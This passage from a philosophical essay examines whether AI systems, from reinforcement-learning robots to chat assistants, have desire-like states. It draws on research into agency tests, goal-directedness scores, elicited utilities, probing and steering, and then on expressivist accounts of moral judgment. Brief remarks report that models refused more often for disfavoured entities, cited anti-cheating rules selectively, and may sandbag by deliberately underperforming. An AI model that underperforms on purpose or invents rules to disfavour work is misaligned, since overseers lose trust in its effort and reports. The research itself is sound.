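A system might qualify as an agent whichever of these theories is true. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that reinforcement learning produces agents and that supervised learning, in which each output has a target, does not. Systems of both kinds learn to produce different outputs for different inputs, which is enough for agency by criteria from Dretske. But reinforcement learning also responds to what outputs are useful for. It produces systems that do well over a whole episode by exploiting the effects of their outputs on later inputs. Butlin says supervised learners only learn better outputs for individual inputs.

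In the robot's update, the target of 7.7 was made up of 5 for the tray it delivered and 2.7 for what the lift made possible next. With a discount of 0, the target would have been 5, and the robot would learn nothing about using one action to prepare for another. It would still learn from reward, but it would have a weaker claim to agency on Butlin's grounds. Knowing how far ahead a system's training counts rewards is therefore more useful for judging its agency than knowing that it was trained by reinforcement learning.

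### Whether behaviour would change if actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that does not require inspecting a system's inner states. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

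Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy and it slips the other way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's chances of getting it are:

- Going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- Going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

The experimenter now swaps the probabilities of finding cheese on the left and right, so that the probability on the right falls to 0.1, and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. If the mouse starts going left, its behaviour depended on what its actions would lead to. If it keeps running right, it may only have been following a habit.

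To find out what a system is aiming at, the experimenter also has to separate ends from means. A mouse that wants only cheese cares where it stands only because its position affects whether it gets any. If she delivers the cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse goes, that mouse should stop responding to changes in the ice. A mouse that still adjusts to stay on the right has some other reason to be there.

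A thermostat fails the test because, if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They say the same about reinforcement learning, where a policy with fixed weights is generally not an agent but the policy together with its training is.

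This verdict helps show where a robot's behaviour came from, but it can mislead about what the robot will do. A released policy that never adapts to new effects may still pursue a target by many routes when the effects are familiar. A network with memory could also learn during one morning that the lift buttons are wired the wrong way round, and adapt without any change to its weights. It would then pass the test by itself. The thermostat fails the test but has a set point by the mistake and persistence criteria, so failing does not establish that a system has no desire-like states.

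Actor-critic systems raise a different problem, which is whether to test each component or the whole system. The critic is supposed to predict reward accurately, and the actor is supposed to follow the critic. Neither is trying to get reward, though the whole system seems to be. Kenton and colleagues suggested that a simpler model with a single agent also describes the pair accurately. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, prove this for a one-step case. The simpler model leaves out the critic and treats the system as one agent that maximises reward, yet it gives the same effects of interventions as the detailed model. Someone who tested each component separately and found no desire for reward could easily miss what the components do together.

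Jørgensen and colleagues also warn against finding agents too easily. Anything, including the rock in the pipe, maximises a score that is the same for every outcome, so they call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two sets of circumstances. They also simulated five countries whose 1,000 citizens voted on pollution levels. When the median vote decided, treating each country as a single agent reduced the error in predicting pollution by 89 percent, compared with assuming that nothing would change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, treating each country as an agent gave worse predictions than assuming no change. A group of agents with preferences may therefore not behave like a single agent with a preference.

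In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference. The thermostat shows why someone might think so, since the answer changes when we include its designers. But two people who agree on which system to test and which effects to change can still discover that one of them was wrong about how it would respond.

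### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The adaptation test gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure. It defines a system as goal-directed towards something to the extent that we can predict the system's choices well by supposing that it is optimising that thing. The definition builds on Dennett's intentional stance.

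Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can see it. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. To calculate its score, one considers cheese-seekers of every level of competence, from random to perfect, and picks the one that predicts the mouse best. Here it is a cheese-seeker that succeeds 80 percent of the time. The score is the average logarithm of the probability this model gave to what the mouse did, minus the same figure for coin tosses:

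score = [0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2] − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a goal of avoiding cheese predicts its behaviour perfectly.

That last result shows that behaviour alone leaves open whether the fleeing mouse dislikes cheese or wants it but has the wrong belief about where it is. Its choices and score are the same in both cases. A tester could distinguish them by correcting the belief, for instance by letting the mouse smell the cheese up close.

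The score also depends heavily on which outcomes the tester measures. A system that always does the same thing in the same situation has the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model against the text it outputs would be uninformative. If a system is steering towards something nobody measured, its score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues also found that the score for a target fell as they made the target easier to hit. This seems right for a measure of evidence, since hitting an easy target does little to show that someone was aiming at it.

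In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude from examples of a mouse in a maze that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. If the maze has no cheese, every way of moving is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse searching desperately and a mouse wandering about both score 0 for goal-directedness. If the cheese is replaced by a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, whether the mouse was "pursuing" the black hole depends on how we set up the model. They also argue that a cheese-seeking mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and that each description fits what it has done so far.

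The case without cheese is a real limitation, and it resembles the problem with Strawson's Weather Watchers, whose desires made no difference to anything observable. But further tests can often answer the question about descriptions. If the mouse ignores a second piece of cheese, or loses interest after a meal of grain, that rules out some of the candidate descriptions. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that there is always a finer distinction to draw, but for many practical purposes the tester can stop once the remaining candidates predict the same behaviour in every situation she cares about.

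Another complaint is that the score mixes up trying and succeeding. A clumsy mouse that badly wants cheese may score lower than an agile one that is mildly interested. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what a system achieves with what it could achieve by using all its relevant abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

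In one task used by Everitt and colleagues, a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, after taking as many imprecise measurements as it likes. As a hypothetical example, if random choices would average 15 cm, the model's measuring ability would allow 17 cm, and its towers average 16 cm, it scores 0.5. Most of the models they tested in spring 2025 scored below 1. Models measured less carefully when measuring was only one step in a larger task, and encouraging prompts helped only a little.

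These scores concern goals that someone gave the model. A low score might mean that the model has no strong tendency to pursue the goal or that it is pursuing something else, while a high score might reflect the model's own goal or a very reliable habit of following instructions. The measure is therefore more useful for predicting how hard a system will work than for determining what, if anything, it wants.

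Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, add evidence from a model's internal activity. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids towards a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference to its performance. Using probes, they recovered a rough map from its internal activity, including approximate positions for the model and the goal, and its moves were broadly consistent with that map. An action can therefore be judged by where the model represents the goal as being, which behaviour alone did not allow in the case of the fleeing mouse.

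The persistence criterion can be applied to one result. Some grids contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wasted moves were towards it. This could reflect a desire-like state about keys or a mistaken expectation that keys will be needed. A tester could state in the prompt that there is no door and that the key does nothing. If the model then ignored the key, its earlier detours probably came from the expectation. If it kept collecting keys, both in grids and in quite different games, a desire-like state would be the better explanation.

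### Pursuing goals and modelling the world

Neither the adaptation test nor the predictive score requires a system to contain a separate goal. Nick Bostrom similarly allowed in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that a highly intelligent optimising system might contain nothing that clearly corresponds to human beliefs and desires. The bare policy in the third hospital robot could be a modest example, since it might reliably get trays to the laboratory without any part of it being recognisable as a desire to get them there.

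There is, however, a limit to how little such a system can contain. Richens and colleagues prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals with several steps must have learned a model of its surroundings. Their agent receives a goal as an input and chooses actions in an environment it can fully observe. Its success rate on every goal of up to *n* steps must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible rate. From its choices alone, one can then work out the probability *P* that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

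√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose the hospital lift works half the time, so *P* is 0.5. If the robot performs perfectly on goals of up to 51 steps, an observer can infer *P* from its choices to within 0.1. If the robot succeeds only half as often as it could, but on goals of up to 1,001 steps, the observer can infer *P* to within about 0.03.

The proof relies on giving the agent choices between incompatible subgoals. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot can satisfy its instructions either by repairing a machine or by finding an engineer. The better option depends on how likely each is to work, so a robot that reliably chooses well must be sensitive to those probabilities. An observer can therefore infer the probabilities by varying the options and recording the robot's choices. The method recovered a good model of a small simulated environment even from agents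 that failed completely at some goals.

Agents that aim only at the immediate result of their next action are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind does not have to encode how its surroundings work. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to less general agents, whose goals combine only two different subgoals.

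The theorem shows that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan, or that any one state inside the agent functions as a belief about the lift. So the theorem is compatible with Bostrom's remark, but it makes "desires and no beliefs" a doubtful description of any capable, general agent, since such an agent must at least have learned a great deal about the world.

Although an agent that can reach many goals must contain a world model, a system can contain a world model without having any goals. Richens and colleagues mention proposals for passive oracles, which are essentially world models that answer questions, and Scientist AI is meant to be one. An accurate map of the hospital inside a neural network is therefore no evidence that the network is trying to reach any location.

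## Checking whether a chat assistant's stated preferences move its behaviour

A tester can ask a chat assistant what it prefers, which she could not do with the hospital robot. Assistants' answers are surprisingly orderly, but it is less clear that the preferences they report affect the rest of their behaviour.

Under the persistence criterion, an assistant's stated preference for saving pandas is weak evidence of a desire until we see what the assistant does when it has a chance to help save some.

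### From choices to utilities

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving $5,000 or a ceramic coffee mug. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question 20 times, ten times in each order, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. If a model picks the money 16 times, its probability of preferring the money is 0.8.

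They then fitted a *Thurstonian model*, which treats the value of an outcome as varying a little from one occasion to the next. Each outcome gets an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the model predicts:

probability of choosing x over y = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It gives 0.5 when the two averages are equal and approaches 1 as *x*'s average rises further above the other. Suppose the money has an average of 1.0 and a spread of 0.6, and the mug has an average of 0.2 and a spread of 0.8. The bottom of the fraction is then 1, and the predicted probability of choosing the money is Φ(0.8), or about 0.79. A computer adjusts all the averages and spreads until the predictions match the observed choices as closely as possible.

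If the choices are coherent, the utilities should also predict choices left out of the fitting. For GPT-4o they predicted 92.0 percent of these correctly, compared with 50.3 percent for a program that answered at random. The largest models also had very few cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have values in a meaningful sense, and that some are disturbing, such as giving unequal weight to lives in different countries. They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, and larger models more often named the option with the highest utility.

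A utility in this sense measures how reliably a language model chooses something, which may have little to do with how much it would do to get it. If someone repeatedly asked a geographer which of two towns was larger, her answers would fit a Thurstonian model very well, but the fitted numbers would reflect her beliefs about population. Similarly, when a language model is asked which of two outcomes it prefers, its answer doesn't bring about either one, and might come from a belief about which outcome is better or which answer suits an assistant.

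### Offering a preferred outcome as a reward

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) gave seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, a way to act on their rankings of outcomes. Each model first chose between outcomes in four areas. Three concerned saving lives, grouped by religion, country or animal species, and the fourth concerned political policies. Utilities fitted to these choices predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average. They were also sensible, since saving more members of the same group almost always had a higher utility than saving fewer.

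Each model then entered a writing competition with an essay, a grant proposal abstract, a technical incident report or a translation from Chinese. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. For example, a model might write one essay to save 60 giant pandas and another on the same topic to save one cockroach. Three other language models judged each pair without seeing the outcomes. They compared the texts in both orders and could declare a tie.

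There were 75 pairs for each combination of model, task and area, or 8,400 in all. If the preferences motivated the models, the text written for the preferred outcome should have won well over half the time. It won 51.2 percent of the pairs that were not ties, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

Zhou and Ackerman ran several controls to find out whether anything could change the quality of the writing:

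| Comparison | Side counted | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred or dispreferred outcome | Preferred | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to make a great effort, or none | Effort | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | Harmful | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |
| Preferred outcome or the ordinary prompt from the effort test | Preferred | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |

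The effort instruction worked in 25 of the 28 combinations. It made the texts longer and richer in unusual words, and raised independent ratings of qualities such as the depth of an essay's argument. The preferred outcomes had no reliable effect on these features.

More than half of the 8,400 pairs were ties, and the win rates leave them out. If we count each tie as half a win, the preferred side's score falls to about 50.6 percent. The experiment can't rule out a very small effect, but it is good evidence against an effect large enough for a reader to notice.

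### Explaining the missing effect

The simplest explanation, which Zhou and Ackerman accept, is that a system can rank outcomes coherently without being motivated by the ranking. They think methods like Mazeika's do not find "desires" of the kind that motivate animals, and that an apparently misaligned preference found this way is not necessarily a safety concern. Other explanations would be more compatible with the system having desires.

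The effort instruction in the last row of the table easily beat the ordinary prompt, so the models had room to improve. Limited ability therefore doesn't explain why a preferred outcome produced no improvement over the same prompt. However, training for helpfulness might set a level of effort that a model gives to every request and changes only when someone asks. A preference could then exist without affecting the work, because the habit of helping would outweigh it.

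The preferences might also be real but weak. A person with a slight preference for blue pens may pick the blue one every time, because it takes no effort, but she wouldn't write a better essay to get one. If so, pairs with a larger gap in utility should show a larger effect. Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable trend like this, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better writing than a prompt with nothing at stake. The tenth of pairs with the largest gaps did reach 57.3 percent, but Ackerman traces that result to the policies. The models seem to have written worse for policies they ranked low, and no better for those they ranked high.

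Perhaps the models didn't believe the sponsor was real. Ackerman has replied that the harmful causes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the writing, and that models allowed to reason before answering rarely expressed suspicion. This reply is good but not conclusive, because harmful words might affect a model's writing even if the model thought the story was invented. The prompts also told the models to focus solely on the task, which an obedient model could have taken as a reason to ignore the sponsor.

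The controls may themselves be evidence of desire-like states. When a user asks for great effort, something steers the text towards satisfying the request, and a careless essay would then be an error in what the model did. A model that is indifferent to pandas could therefore still have a desire-like state about doing what users ask. But the improvement can also be explained without such a state. Text that follows "You are a world-class essayist" is usually better than text that follows "You are a skilled essayist", so a model could write better by continuing its prompt plausibly. The role cue worked without changing what was at stake, which fits this explanation well.

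When a cause was harmful, the models may have written worse to keep it from being funded. Alternatively, the harmful words may be a trigger in Ward's sense, which makes the writing worse regardless of its consequences.

The results so far fit both accounts. A tester could distinguish them by reversing the promise, so that the sponsor funds research on bioweapons *unless* the model's essay wins. A model that was acting to prevent the research should now write better, whereas one that was only reacting to the words should write worse again.

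### Behaviour that does follow preferences

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied five leading models and 72 entities to which a user might donate. Each model chose between every pair of entities, and also ranked 36 of them directly. The two rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. As a control, the models ranked the entities alphabetically, with almost no errors. This shows that they could follow ranking instructions, but it also illustrates that a coherent ranking doesn't require any desire.

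In separate queries, Slama and colleagues asked the models which of two entities a user should give money to, without telling them to act on their preferences. The advice followed the models' earlier preferences very closely, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about entities they ranked low (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83).

The advice is weaker evidence of desire than it appears from these figures. Asking a model which entity it prefers is similar to asking which one to give to, and a belief that one entity does more good could produce the same answer to both. The refusals are stronger evidence, because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing, but a model might still refuse because an entity is controversial. A tester can't rely on the reasons models give, either. In a later task, one model was more likely to cite a rule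 against cheating when its help would benefit an entity it ranked low.

That later task resembled Zhou and Ackerman's competition. The models answered reading questions for a user who would donate the winnings to a specified entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the entity, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no reliable difference. The largest effect was under one percentage point, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. On longer tasks that required tools, Slama and colleagues found no effect, though they ran too few trials to detect a small one. They suggest that training for helpfulness may suppress preferences, or that the preferences may be learned associations that have little effect on behaviour. According to the summary of the work from the UK's AI Security Institute, Slama and colleagues did not directly measure sandbagging, which is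 deliberate underperformance.

Preferences between tasks may be closer to action than preferences between outcomes. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models how motivated they were to do various tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100. The models gave high ratings to tasks such as explaining code and low ratings to tasks such as counting to a billion. In separate sessions, the models chose between two tasks and carried out the one they chose. When a model picked the same task twice, it had rated that task about 12 points higher on average than the alternative. Higher ratings also correlated moderately with better work (0.33 to 0.41).

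Nahum and colleagues then tried to change the models' motivation. When they told a model that its effort would make no real difference, its work got worse. A promised reward of $1,000 made models more likely to choose a task, but promises and encouragement did not reliably improve the work itself. As in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, an attractive outcome could affect which option a model selected without making it work harder.

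Ackerman points out that a model's rating of how much it likes a task may be a prediction of how well it will do, which is more like a belief than a desire. Such a prediction could explain both the model's choice of task and the quality of its work. Zhou and Ackerman avoid this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the outcome.

Preferences can also change when other agents are involved. According to *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in tasks designed to measure preferences than in strategic games. A tester who used only the preference tasks would have overestimated how much concern for others the models showed in the games.

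### Internal states that track and change choices

If preferences affect which task a model selects, some internal state should explain how. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for such a state in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They had each model choose between pairs of tasks to complete, and fitted a utility to each task from these choices. They then trained a simple probe to predict the utilities from the model's internal activity as it read one task at a time. The probe picks out a direction in that activity, the *preference vector*. The further the activity lies along this direction, the more strongly the model should prefer the task. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

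A probe could achieve this without finding any preference. If a model tends to choose mathematics, for example, the probe might only be detecting that a task is mathematical. Gilg and colleagues therefore distinguish *evaluative* representations (this ice cream is good) from *descriptive* ones (this ice cream is cold). They count a representation as evaluative only if it predicts preferences across tasks and contexts, changes when the preferences change, and alters choices when researchers alter it.

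To test the second requirement, the researchers changed the prompt. When they told the model that it adored cheese, the probe scored tasks about cheese higher and the model chose them more often. When they gave Gemma an evil character, the scores reversed. The probe scored harmful responses 4.5 points below harmless ones when it read the ordinary assistant's activity, and 1.2 points above when it read the evil character's. The scores from a comparison probe, which had access only to another model's encoding of the text, did not reverse, so the wording alone is unlikely to explain the change.

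To test the third requirement, they *steered* Gemma, which means adding a direction to its internal activity while it runs. They added the preference vector at the words describing one task and subtracted it at the words describing the other. Depending on the direction and strength of the steering, the probability that Gemma chose the first task ranged from about 1 percent to about 99 percent. A random direction of the same size had no effect. An earlier report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, found a shift of only about 17 percent, on pairs where the model was already undecided. In the later experiments, steering worked best at an earlier layer than the one where the probe predicted best, so a weak result at one layer is poor evidence that a state has no influence.

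In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated preferences by adding directions that represent emotion concepts to its activations while it compared activities. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which an activity with a 212-point lead would be chosen about 77 percent of the time. The model only said which activity it would prefer and did not go on to do it.

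Gemma's preference vector is much better evidence of a desire-like state than a ranking alone, because changing the vector changes the model's behaviour. Like the hospital robot's estimated values, the vector may be only one part of a desire-like state. The other part would be the process that selects the higher-scoring option.

It is less clear whose desire this would be. The vector that Gilg and colleagues found in the ordinary assistant also steered the choices of other characters, including the evil one, and they found no clear sign of a preference that all the characters shared. The state seems to track what the current character favours. The earlier report also found that a probe could predict the assistant's preferences from the activity of the base version of Gemma, although less accurately. The base model may only represent what a character would like, which is belief-like, and later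 training may have given that representation control over choices. Deciding whether Gemma has desires as an assistant therefore doesn't settle whether the underlying model wants anything when it plays another character.

A successful probe also does not always find a state that controls behaviour. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied how a model handles conflicting instructions, such as to answer in JSON or in plain text. Adding the direction that best separated the cases raised the steering score only from 0.132 to 0.156, and introduced refusals and repetition. Adding an average of four other probes raised it to 0.530. In *Representation Without Control* (2026), a direction inside a small model distinguished results that were already settled from those that existed only on paper, but steering with it only weakly controlled the model's bets.

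### Why internal evidence needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that the search for internal evidence should start from observations of what a system does in many contexts. They object to the common method of listing the typical features of a belief or desire and then searching the network for a state that has them, because different attitudes can share many features.

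One of Friedman and Duede's examples is the difference between believing a claim and accepting it for practical purposes. A lawyer preparing a defence may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. A probe for what a system treats as true could respond in the same way to both attitudes. Separating them requires changing the evidence and the practical stakes, and checking whether the system still treats the claim as true. Friedman and Duede think desires need similar treatment. They doubt that even perfect access to a network's internal states would be enough to identify desires, because desires have many typical effects, including on action and attention.

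They draw a parallel with research on weakly electric fish, which sense objects through their own electric fields. Scientists had studied the fish by applying signals across the whole body. They then watched the fish catch prey and realised that prey produce much narrower signals. When they applied those, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Similarly, a researcher who examines a language model only while it answers "A" or "B" might miss whatever guides it through a long task.

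Zhou and Ackerman's experiment supports this argument. Someone with only the forced choices and an accurate probe could have reported strong preferences about outcomes, but would have been wrong to expect those preferences to affect the essays. Behavioural evidence has limits too. In the case of the harmful causes, two mechanisms can produce the same bad essay, and finding the internal state responsible would help to decide between them. Friedman and Duede allow for this, since they want to continue the internal research, with behaviour guiding it.

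### A procedure for testing an assistant

Suppose an assistant says it would rather see money go to a nature reserve than to a car park. A tester could check whether the assistant has a desire-like state about the reserve as follows.

1. Elicit the ranking. She asks about many pairs of outcomes in both orders and with different wording, fits utilities, and checks them against choices she held back. She also asks which outcome most people would think better. If the assistant gives the same ranking for both questions, its "preference" may only be a belief about what is good or popular.
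2. Offer the outcome as an incentive. The assistant does the same task several times, and only the promised result changes. In half the trials, the reserve gets the money if the work succeeds, and in the other half it gets the money if the work fails. Afterwards she asks the assistant what its work would have led to, because it can't act on a promise it has misunderstood.
3. Add controls. An instruction to try harder shows whether the quality of the work can change and whether the judges can detect it. A prompt with no outcome shows whether the reserve improves the work or the car park makes it worse. She also needs enough trials. To measure a win rate to within two percentage points, she needs about 2,400 independent pairs that are not ties. If ties are as common as in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, she has to collect about 5,200.
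4. Intervene. She finds a direction that predicts the assistant's choices, strengthens it at the words "nature reserve" in the incentive prompt, and checks whether the work changes. She compares this with a random direction of the same size, makes sure the text remains fluent, and tries several layers before concluding that the direction has no effect.
5. Repeat the tests across contexts. Friedman and Duede list four things to vary: the model's training and standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools it can use, and the earlier conversation. Tools are especially useful, because an assistant that can send emails or move money has more than one way to help the reserve. She should also change the character the assistant is playing.

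The reversed promise in the second step does most to separate a desire from a reaction to words:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The ranking is coherent, but the work never changes. | A belief-like state, a habit of answering, or a preference too weak to affect effort |
| Mentioning the reserve improves the work, whichever result would fund it. | A trigger, or a change in the style of writing |
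| The work improves when success funds the reserve and gets worse when failure does. | A desire-like state about the reserve, at least in this context |
| The last pattern also appears with other tools and other characters. | A desire-like state that does not depend on one role |

If the result in the first row doesn't change, that is evidence only against a desire for that outcome. The assistant may still have a desire-like state about completing the task or obeying the user, and the same procedure can test for those. To test for a desire to obey, the tester could block the usual way of carrying out an instruction and see whether the assistant finds another.

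## What a system without desires expresses if expressivism is true

Suppose a system has no desire-like states of any kind, and when a user asks about cruelty it writes "Torturing animals for fun is wrong". If expressivism is true, there is a short argument that the system has not made a moral judgment:

1. To judge that something is wrong is to have a desire-like attitude against it.
2. The system has no desire-like attitudes.
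3. So the system does not judge that torturing animals for fun is wrong.

The quality of the system's reasoning doesn't affect whether it makes moral judgments. It might know more about animal pain than any vet, notice an inconsistency in the user's views, and apply the word "wrong" correctly to cases nobody has discussed. It would do all of this using belief-like states, and according to the opening premise, no number of those amounts to a moral judgment.

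Gregory (2017), in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, uses *conativism* for the view that all normative judgments are desires. He thinks expressivists who rely on the classic argument from motivation are committed to this view. That argument says that moral judgments motivate and that only desires can motivate. If the argument works, it shows that moral judgments are desires, not merely that they aren't beliefs.

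The conclusion concerns the system's state, not the meaning of its sentence. When a vending machine displays "Thank you", the words are a conventional way of expressing gratitude, though the machine isn't grateful. Similarly, the torture sentence keeps its meaning in English whoever or whatever writes it, and it may lead a reader to disapprove of something.

### Feeling, disapproval and planning

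Expressivists disagree about which attitude a moral judgment is, and a system might be able to have some of these attitudes but not others.

A. J. Ayer held in 1936 that calling an act wrong adds nothing to its description but shows a feeling, much as a tone of horror would. On this version of expressivism, a system must be able to feel in order to make moral judgments, which is different from having desires. A robot that consistently kept people from hurting animals but felt nothing would make no moral judgment. A creature might also feel horror at torture without wanting it to stop, as a cinema audience can be horrified by a scene without wanting the film changed. If horror is only a sensation, this creature could judge torture wrong and have no desires. But a feeling that never inclines its owner to avoid, prevent or regret anything is hard to recognise as a feeling *against* something.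 Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, add that it is hard to say what would give an AI the felt quality of fear or happiness.

Charles Stevenson analysed "This is wrong" as roughly "I disapprove of this; do so as well", and Simon Blackburn also starts from disapproval. A woman can disapprove of bullfighting while she is asleep or thinking about something else, because her disapproval consists largely in dispositions, such as to stay away, argue against it and think worse of people who go. Gregory gives a good reason to doubt that anything could disapprove without having desire-like states. If disapproval can motivate, and only desires can motivate, then disapproval is desire-like. If it can't motivate, expressivists lose their main reason for denying that moral judgments are beliefs.

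Disapproval also seems to require more than a desire, since a farmer can want the rain to stop without disapproving of it. Blackburn holds that moral attitudes tend to involve attitudes towards other people's attitudes, such as hostility to those who see nothing wrong with bullfighting. So an assistant might have a desire-like state about keeping animals safe and still not disapprove of torturing them.

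Allan Gibbard's version is the easiest for a machine to satisfy. As Margaret Shea explains in *Why Plan-Expressivists Can't Pick up the Moral Slack*, Gibbard identifies normative judgments with plans, which are desire-like attitudes that settle what to do in expected or hypothetical circumstances. If I judge that I should leave, I plan to leave. If I judge that Jane should leave, I plan to leave in case I am ever in exactly her circumstances. The torture sentence would then express something like a plan not to torture animals for fun, whoever's position one is in. (Gibbard's fuller account of "wrong" also involves guilt and anger, so the plan would have to cover what to feel as well.)

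Planning doesn't require feeling or attraction. Someone can plan to keep a promise they find tedious. The hospital robot that searched its map for a route to the laboratory had at least a simple plan. So a system without desires in the everyday sense might still make moral judgments as Gibbard understands them. A purely representational system could not make such judgments, because plans have world-to-mind fit.

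In conversation, a system's prediction of its own behaviour can easily be mistaken for a plan. Suppose a tester asks a system what it would do if it controlled a laboratory's equipment, and it answers that it would refuse to run a cruel experiment. The answer might only be a prediction. It expresses a plan if the state that produced the answer would also determine what the system did once it controlled the equipment.

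### What else the sentence could be

If the system isn't judging anything wrong, it must be using the sentence in some other way. In 1952, R. M. Hare described an *inverted-commas* use of moral words, in which calling an act "wrong" means only that it is what people call "wrong". Frank and Klincewicz note that many *internalists* interpret psychopaths' moral claims this way. Internalists hold that making a moral judgment necessarily involves some motivation to act on it. In the inverted-commas use, the torture sentence is a report that is true if the relevant people call such torture wrong, and a system without desires could believe it.

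A questioner can detect this use by separating the act from people's opinion of it. She might ask whether torturing animals for fun would be all right if everyone came to approve of it. A system that is reporting opinion should say yes, or ask whose opinion she means. Someone who disapproves of the torture will usually say that it would still be wrong. A system reporting opinion might say this too, if it uses "wrong" to mean what people *now* call wrong, so she should also ask whether people now could be mistaken. For such a system, that is like asking whether English speakers are mistaken to call dogs "dogs".

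The system might instead be writing the sentence for a character, as a novelist might write it for a kindly vet. The questioner can test this by asking the system to drop the role or take another. If the system no longer expresses the view outside the vet's role, and defends cockfights just as readily when it plays their promoter, the sentence was only part of the role.

A third possibility is that the system is predicting what a moral speaker would say. Frank and Klincewicz compare an AI that simulates human moral judgment to a weather-forecasting model. They point out that a weather model could also produce instructions, such as "do not go outside!" Nobody would conclude that it wanted people to stay indoors.

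Prediction is much harder to detect by questioning, because a good predictor gives whatever answers a moral speaker would give, including that torture would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. The questioner has to change the evidence about who is speaking, for example by putting the same question in the middle of an eighteenth-century pamphlet in favour of bull-baiting. If the system then defends cruelty to animals, it is probably predicting what the pamphlet's author would say. If it gives the same answer in many such settings, it probably has a stable state about torture, but this could be a belief-like state or an attitude against torture. To find out which, the questioner has to give the system some control over how an animal is treated.

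### Whether the system disagrees with anyone

Suppose Ted reads the sentence and replies that torturing animals for fun is fine. Stevenson thought that moral disagreement is largely disagreement in attitude, like that between two people who want to eat at different restaurants. By this standard, Ted and the system do not disagree, because the system has no attitude for his to conflict with. On Gibbard's account, Ted would disagree with someone who had a contrary plan for the same circumstances, but the system has no plans. If the sentence is a report that people call such torture wrong, Ted can even accept it and still say that the torture is fine.

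The two sentences still conflict, because a reader who accepted both the system's sentence and Ted's would have conflicting attitudes. Two road signs at a junction conflict in a similar way if one reads "Turn left" and the other "Turn right". No driver can obey both, although neither sign has a desire. An expressivist can therefore explain why the exchange looks like a disagreement without attributing an attitude to the system.

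### What its moral inferences are made of

The system can also produce valid moral arguments, such as this one:

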